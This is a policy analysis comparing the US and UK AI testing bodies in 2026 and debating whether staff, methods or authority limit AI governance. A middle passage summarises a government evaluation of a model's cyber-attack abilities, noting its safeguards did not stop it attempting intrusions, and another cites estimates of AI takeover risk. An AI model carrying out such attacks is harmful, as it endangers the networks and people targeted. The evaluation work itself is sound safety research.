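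Both July assessments covered Chinese models, perhaps because officials were happier to publicise the flaws of foreign companies. Another, more innocent explanation, at least for GLM-5.2, is that anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so the centre needed no agreement with its developer and had no confidential information to protect.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic

In June the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, told Anthropic on national security grounds to stop foreigners from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government needs its own testers for a decision like this, and the US had them. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline and that Fall had been briefed on what it could do.

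The evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. According to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. None of the seven officials Politico named as weighing in on the government's first response worked for the centre. Transformer also describes CAISI as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

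Fall had a larger part in what came next, holding technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he was behind the talks on restoring access. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Somebody with technical knowledge presumably had to judge whether it had. But Bessent and Wiles were also pressing the department to restore access, and it is unclear whether Lutnick would have kept the restrictions if the centre's tests had come out worse.

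Political leaders are entitled to overrule a test result, because they also have to consider things like trade and relations with allies. But nobody had to ask for the centre's findings before deciding, so it was in a weaker position than an adviser whom ministers consult and sometimes overrule.

### From Fall's resignation to the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration didn't explain his departure, so it is weak evidence that he felt ignored. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent leader in November. In July the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISSI.

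On 29 September Trump ordered officials to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The centre took its present name soon afterwards.

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. The request to report informally to the White House, which the Associated Press revealed in November, fits this plan.

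### What AISI's staff have produced

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the model's tests and risks. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Technical staff at a testing body can directly make a model safer without any legal power, by finding weaknesses that the developer then has a chance to fix.

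The count is only a crude comparison of the two teams. AISI has far more people looking for weaknesses. Developers decide what to put in their cards, and CAISI may have reported flaws that they did not credit to it. The June order also lets the NSA's director decide when developers see the new classified assessments, which could make such credit rarer in the United States.

AISI's published work is easier to judge. Its joint study with CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company's deadline for letting anyone download it. The testers used two main exercises.

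The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The strongest models reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

The second exercise was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven.

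One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of anything from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, so the exercise was easier than attacking a well-run company. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An official who saw only the headline finding, that Kimi K3 performs well below the frontier, might miss that it could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself.

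The study was directly relevant to the Trump administration's debate at the time over whether to restrict Chinese models. It also shows that CAISI's staff could still do this work in the week their director resigned. Because the two bodies did the study together, it cannot show which has the better evaluators.

### Where AISI's influence comes from

AISI's staff have personal links to decision-makers. Transformer reports that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the institute got an interim director who had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and feeds its findings into regulation.

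These links explain how AISI's findings could reach ministers, but they do not prove that ministers acted on them. Transformer, the only source for most of this, says that AISI "appears" to have more influence across government, but describes no case in which a British minister changed a decision because of an AISI test. A proper comparison of the two bodies would need such cases for Britain as well as the American record from June.

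AISI also has no regulatory powers, so a developer could refuse to supply a model, allow too little time to test it, or release it without fixing the problems AISI found. The AI Office in Brussels has legal powers but far fewer technical staff.

A British tester also depends on the American government, because most of the companies involved are American. A US order to cut off foreign access to a model could cut off AISI too, unless the government made an exception. Hiring more evaluators in London would not remove that risk.

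### Is it better to be closer to the White House?

Critics who fear political interference with CAISI's findings see its new reporting line as a loss of independence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, made a different criticism to the Associated Press, arguing that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

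Some evidence supports Toh's view. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the White House cyber office declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for information.

The case for the move is that CAISSI had already lost influence at the Commerce Department. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. If Fall had reported to the White House in June, he might have been present when officials discussed Anthropic. The move could also help the centre get more money, which Kratsios has told Congress it would benefit from.

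AISI's experience supports part of this argument. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister directly, and the institute has still published its research, so a testing body can be close to the head of government and keep publishing. The freedom of its staff to publish results that embarrass the government or a favoured company matters more than that closeness.

The American record on that point is discouraging, because Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing and is one of the two people its senior staff would report to. CAISI could also gain influence while losing independence, with a larger budget and the president's attention, while the public learns less about what it finds.

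The centre's place in the new arrangements is still uncertain. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton, to report within 120 days on AI risks and standards for advanced models, among other subjects. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names eight leaders, members and outside participants, none from CAISSI. The task force may still use CAISSI's staff, but other people would report their findings to the president.

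### Experts whom nobody has to heed

Technical findings can change what happens to a model by several routes, and the two bodies differ on most of them.

| Route | CAISSI in 2026 | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers learn of a weakness and can fix it | Tests models under voluntary agreements, but the GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable cards credit it with no vulnerabilities | The same cards credit it with several |
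| Outsiders read the results | Restricted from June, with assessments of two Chinese models in July | Continues to publish |
| Senior politicians hear from the staff | Little sign of it in June, with closer links planned from October | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister |
| The law makes somebody act on the results | No | No |

More money would probably help CAISSI with the first of these, because a larger team would find more weaknesses. It would have made less difference to the restrictions on Anthropic, because the centre already had test results and other people made the decision. CAISSI employs highly skilled specialists such as Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. Under the earlier model of shortages, they would count as staff who use their knowledge, because they test AI models, but that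 model leaves out whether anyone with authority uses the results.

H.R. 9363 would give the centre legal status, which could make it harder to abolish and, Transformer suggests, might also help attract talent. The bill calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, and some legislators have discussed the Departments of Energy, State or War. The argument for moving it is that NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department also has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

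Moving CAISSI would not oblige anyone to read its reports. Congress could instead require the Commerce Secretary to get a written assessment from the centre before restricting a frontier model or lifting a restriction, and to publish a summary unless the NSA objects. The secretary could still overrule the staff but would have to do so knowingly. In an emergency, the assessment could come within days after the decision. The centre already had test results when the government acted against Anthropic.

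## Whether people or technical research limit governance more

Test results seem to have had little influence on the restrictions on Anthropic. If that is often the case, a legislature or donor who wants better AI governance should first pay for something other than specialists. Some people argue instead that governments mainly lack staff, or techniques for the staff to use.

### Three claims about the bottleneck

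Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, called talent "the number one bottleneck" for the AI Office. They reasoned that the Office has to answer open questions to decide whether models pose systemic risks. To do so, it needs people from highly competitive fields at every level, from scientific advisers to policy officers. They also thought the Office would struggle to attract good staff without a well-qualified leader.

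Petropoulos and Reddel's point about leadership has not held up well. The Office attracted specialists from Oxford, RAND and Google even though its safety unit had no permanent head until January 2026. Their point about unanswered questions also supports the rival view that governments lack techniques. If nobody knows how to assess systemic risk, the Office needs research as well as staff, and Petropoulos and Reddel want scientists partly to do that research.

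People who think technical research limits governance more argue that a law may require a company to do something, or an official to check something, that nobody can yet do reliably. Hiring more officials will not help with that duty, they argue, so the money should go to research until a technique exists.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post on forums for people worried about AI risk, argues that the field has neglected talking to policymakers, so extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research. According to the post, most of the best safety practices are basic ideas that people have known from the start, but competition discourages companies from adopting them, so governments have to enforce them.

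The post estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It also reports that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did in 2023. These figures are weak evidence of a bottleneck, because nobody knows the right ratio of researchers to advocates, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 despite industry's lead in meetings.

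The post also cites tentative personal estimates by Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He puts the risk of an AI takeover, under certain conditions, at about 45% if the world makes roughly its present effort and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. Part of that drop comes from giving technical safety researchers more time, so it depends on research as well as politics.

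### Rules that assume techniques nobody has

Reuel and colleagues' position paper documents the technical gaps in detail by comparing official texts from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research in 2024. The table gives examples. Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Rule | What somebody must be able to do | State of the technique in 2024 |
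|---|---|---|
| AI Act, data for high-risk systems | Find and reduce bias | No agreed way to turn fairness into a technical requirement |
| AI Act and President Biden's 2023 order, large models | Tell whether a company is training one | No method of verifying it |
| AI Act and Biden's order, testing | Evaluate models comprehensively and reliably | No tests at all for many risks, and doubts about what existing tests measure |
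| Biden's order, security of weights | Prevent leaks | Leaks had happened, and ideas such as self-destructing models were not ready for use |
| Biden's order, AI-generated content | Recognise it | Progress on watermarks, but content without one was hard to detect |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms | Keep output in line with official values | Training could steer models but not guarantee the result |

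More research would not close all these gaps. The gap on bias is partly political, because legislators have to choose which kind of error matters, as the Idaho example showed. On compute, officials can check a training run that a company declares but have no direct way to discover an undeclared one. One proposal is to build chips that report or limit their own computations. Even without such chips, investigators could look for large chip purchases or heavy electricity use, so extra staff would partly make up for the missing technique.

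Testing is a clearer case of a missing technique. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, but months later, with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, the system did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Ten inspectors watching the machine at Anthropic would have been as wrongly reassured as one, because good results in one office did not predict results in another.

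The position paper doesn't say whether techniques or people matter more. It calls for both, and it offers its research topics as examples, not a ranking. Some of its American examples no longer apply, because President Trump revoked Biden's executive order before researchers could develop the techniques needed to carry it out.

A rule that requires companies to test for a danger before good tests exist can still be useful, because it gives them a reason to pay for better ones. The risk is that companies run a poor test and the regulator accepts it because nothing better exists.

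### Six capacities

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) is the research agenda promised in the position paper, published later the same year. It defines the field as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work can show where governments need to intervene, help them compare options, or make a rule enforceable. The definition excludes research that only makes AI systems safer. The paper sorts the open problems by six capacities that governance requires and by whether they concern data, compute, models or deployment.

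| Capacity | What it allows | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating a system's abilities, risks and effects on society | Making evaluations reliable |
| Access | Studying systems and their data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Letting outsiders examine a company's model |
| Verification | Checking claims about how a company built a system and how it behaves | Confirming where chips are and what they compute |
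| Security | Protecting systems from theft and tampering | Building models that resist harmful modification |
| Operationalisation | Turning laws and principles into technical procedures | Translating policy goals into requirements |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its effects develop | Predicting future developments |

Assessment seems to have advanced most since then. AISI and CAISI published a study of Kimi K3's hacking abilities only a week after the model's release, although the study used a simulated network without defenders.

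Access has improved largely through developers' agreements with CAISSI and the AI Office's new powers. The EU's code of practice has advanced operationalisation only partly, because it lets developers choose their evaluation methods. Verification seems to have improved less, and audits such as those in Illinois will still rely largely on records and interviews, although technical proof would be stronger.

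Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, found a similar imbalance in one field. They searched 79,954 records of papers published between 2018 and April 2026 for work that evaluates AI on foreign policy tasks, such as negotiation or crisis response. They found 12, overwhelmingly about assessment rather than the other capacities. They also checked 500 excluded records and found no missed papers. If those 500 were a random sample, the search could still have missed up to about 0.6% of the rest, or some 470 papers. Governments also have reasons to keep this work secret. The study is therefore better evidence of the imbalance than of the total amount of work.

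Reuel and colleagues say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, because many decisions are not technical and some of the tools conflict. For example, giving outsiders broad access to a model can make it less secure, and chips that report on large training runs could also help a government spy on legitimate users.

### Inputs that replace each other and inputs that are useless alone

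Whether people or technical research limit governance more has a fixed answer only if people, methods and authority combine in certain ways. Some inputs can replace each other. For example, a regulator that needs 20 checks can divide them between officials and contractors in any proportion. Other inputs are useless alone. An inspector can offer only an opinion without a reliable test, and the test is no use unless someone can run it.

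Suppose a regulator oversees ten models and wants to check each for four risks, which makes 40 checks a year. Let P be the number of checks its staff have time for, M the number for which a trustworthy method exists, and A the number whose results the regulator has the legal power and political backing to act on. If every check needs all three, and the regulator does the useful checks first, then:

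useful checks = the smallest of P, M and A

The table uses invented numbers for four regulators. The last three columns show how many useful checks each would do if one input increased by ten.

| Regulator | P | M | A | Useful checks now | Ten more P | Ten more M | Ten more A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of staff | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Short of methods | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
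| Short of authority | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly balanced | 10 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

All four regulators do ten useful checks, so an outsider who saw only the results could not tell them apart. The nearly balanced regulator is short of staff today, but hiring enough people for ten more checks would add only two useful ones, because methods would then become the limit. Advice to hire would be right only for those two checks.

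The formula is too strict, because people and methods can partly replace each other. The regulator that is short of methods has spare staff time for 20 checks. Suppose it moves ten checks' worth of that time to designing tests, which makes five more checks possible each year. P falls to 20, while M rises to 15 after one year and 20 after two, so the regulator does 15 useful checks and then 20. This works only if some of its staff have the third level of skill, because lawyers could not design the tests.

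Better methods can also save staff time. If an automated test halves the work in each check, the understaffed regulator can do 20 checks without hiring anyone. More efficient evaluation is one of the open problems in the catalogue. Other regulators can also use a published test, whereas a week of an official's time can't be reused. But research may fail, while a competent new inspector will almost certainly complete some checks.

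The example leaves out computing power, which would add another limit. According to the World Economic Forum's *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, a small number of frontier companies control technical talent, computing resources and evaluation capabilities. A government that hires one of their evaluators does not also get the machines and tools that made the evaluator productive.

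### What each claim predicts

If a shortage of people is the main constraint on a governance body, adding staff without new methods should lead to a larger number of sound findings. If the main constraint is a lack of methods, the added staff should produce more reports, but the reports should be no more reliable. If it is a lack of authority, the findings may increase in number and quality, but decisions should stay the same until the law or the body's political backing changes.

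The AI Office's record before August 2026 supports the claim about authority. Its staff grew by more than half in the preceding 20 months, but it could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until its powers began, and it used them within weeks. That first use of its powers was mostly legal work, so it is weak evidence of what limits the Office now. If the Office gets the 38 proposed posts and its reviews become faster but no more thorough, methods are probably the next limit.

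Comparing AISI and CAISI gives some support to the claim that a shortage of people limits governance more than a lack of technical research does. The two bodies probably differ less in their methods than in their size, since neither can compel developers and they have worked together on tests. Developers credit AISI, the larger body, with finding more vulnerabilities, but it also has more money, and developers choose whom to credit.

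AISI's experiments with compute favour the claim about methods, because more testers working under the old cap would have repeated the same underestimate.

Other cases show that staff are necessary, but not that they are the bottleneck. The AI projects at the IRS stalled without enough people, but losing any other essential input would have had the same effect. In the table, a regulator that is short of authority would also do fewer useful checks if it lost most of its staff. Only adding staff can show whether they were the bottleneck, and governments have rarely done so without changing other things too.

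A shortage of technically literate people does not always limit governance more than gaps in technical research do. A regulator may need neither evaluators nor new methods for a decision that rests on ordinary law, such as the Italian order against ChatGPT.

Lack of political will appears to be the most common reason that countries do not regulate AI at all. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* says most states worry more about overregulating AI than about underregulating it. Even so, a legislature that is unwilling to regulate today might sensibly fund staff and research now. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that crises can break political resistance, but that the quality of the resulting rules depends heavily on institutional and technical preparation. A government that starts recruiting after a disaster and hires as slowly as Spain's AI agency will probably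 write its rules before the recruits arrive.

### How many people work on each

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and that 500 people in 49 organisations did non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. It estimates that the non-technical workforce is growing by roughly 30% a year and the technical workforce by 21%. These figures do not show which of the two is short of people.

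An earlier count by the same author found 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022. At 30% annual growth, the 100 non-technical staff would have become about 220 by 2025, so much of the apparent fivefold growth probably comes from a more complete list of organisations.

The author found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. Commenters from two of the organisations disputed the results. One reported about 18 technical staff where the list had 10, and the other thought perhaps a quarter of their organisation's 25 listed staff were relevant. One version of the technical list also includes the same organisation twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

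For judging government capacity, the categories are a bigger problem than the errors. Technical safety staff mostly try to understand AI systems or make them safer, and only some build tools that a regulator could use. The non-technical group consists largely of think tank staff, academics and campaigners. In one version of the list, only 85 of the 489 non-technical staff work for the AI Office, AISI or CAISI. The totals of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff therefore don't show how many people develop methods for regulators or how many officials could use them.

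Other sources are no more precise. Olson's newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggests that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Pal's *No good AI governance without good measurement* (2026) calls for better data on the AI workforce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, found no reliable headcount for 2026 and "close to zero" public information on what governance organisations need.

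### Which skills do employers find scarcer?

Recent surveys suggest that policy experience is hard to find, but employers were not asked to compare it directly with technical skill. *Survey results* (2025), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. The people they found hardest to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. The AI Office must recruit from the last group. Technical researchers are not on the list. However, the summary is a newsletter for job hunters and omits the number of leaders who gave each answer.

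MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The main problem for technical organisations was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. Technically strong candidates for governance roles often did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. The interviewees thought people learned much of this only by working in government. Few of the interviews concerned governance, and MATS has a reason to notice gaps that training could fill.

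Technical research has a much larger supply of newcomers than governance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, and gives a guess in the mid-hundreds for governance and policy. Many of the research programmes accept under 3% of applicants. The paper's author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot.

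These numbers are also hard to reconcile with the headcount. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. At that rate, 2,000 fellows would add 1,600 people in one year to a technical field that had about 600 staff in 2025. Either the headcount misses most of the field, or some people complete several fellowships, or most fellows do not find such jobs. Any of these would make a general shortage of junior technical researchers less plausible.

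The scarcest candidates are probably those with both technical and policy knowledge, or with enough experience to work alone. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found in three years of adverts that employers often wanted research skills combined with others, such as policy or management. According to BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers in research, policy and communications all struggled to find people who could lead work independently. The governance side already had a shortage in 2023, when *Some talent needs in AI governance* reported that few people could develop concrete policy proposals.

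These employers are mostly charities, research groups and companies. A testing body that caps pay and requires citizenship may face a different job market, and government posts can go unfilled for reasons unrelated to skills.

### Do both draw on the same people?

If the same specialists would either develop tests or work for regulators, hiring more of them for one job would leave fewer for the other. Moving ten researchers to the AI Office, for example, would then increase its technical staff but slow the development of new tests.

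The objection applies mainly to people who can design and run tests. Legal officers and strategy advisers do not leave a laboratory when they learn to question a company's claims. Few technical people seem to move into governance anyway. A commenter on *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, attributes this to unwillingness, not knowing how to switch, and a lack of advanced training. This is one person's impression, and the commenter has a reason to want more recruits because they favour a treaty against developing superintelligence.

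Governance and technical research do compete for senior researchers. Suppose a researcher supervises four juniors who cannot yet work without her. If she joins a regulator that gives her no team, research loses the work of five people and the regulator gains one. If the regulator also hires four juniors for her to supervise, it gains five, and the large number of fellowship applicants suggests that it could find them. Either way, her old team needs a new supervisor, so research loses something, at least until one of the juniors can take over.

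AI tools may change this balance. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and judgement and the ability to check AI-written work to become more valuable. That would make senior people even more important to both governance work and technical research.

The loss to research when specialists join government also depends on what the government lets them share. A researcher at AISI can keep publishing methods that others use, while one at CAISI could share much less during the 2026 limits on publication.
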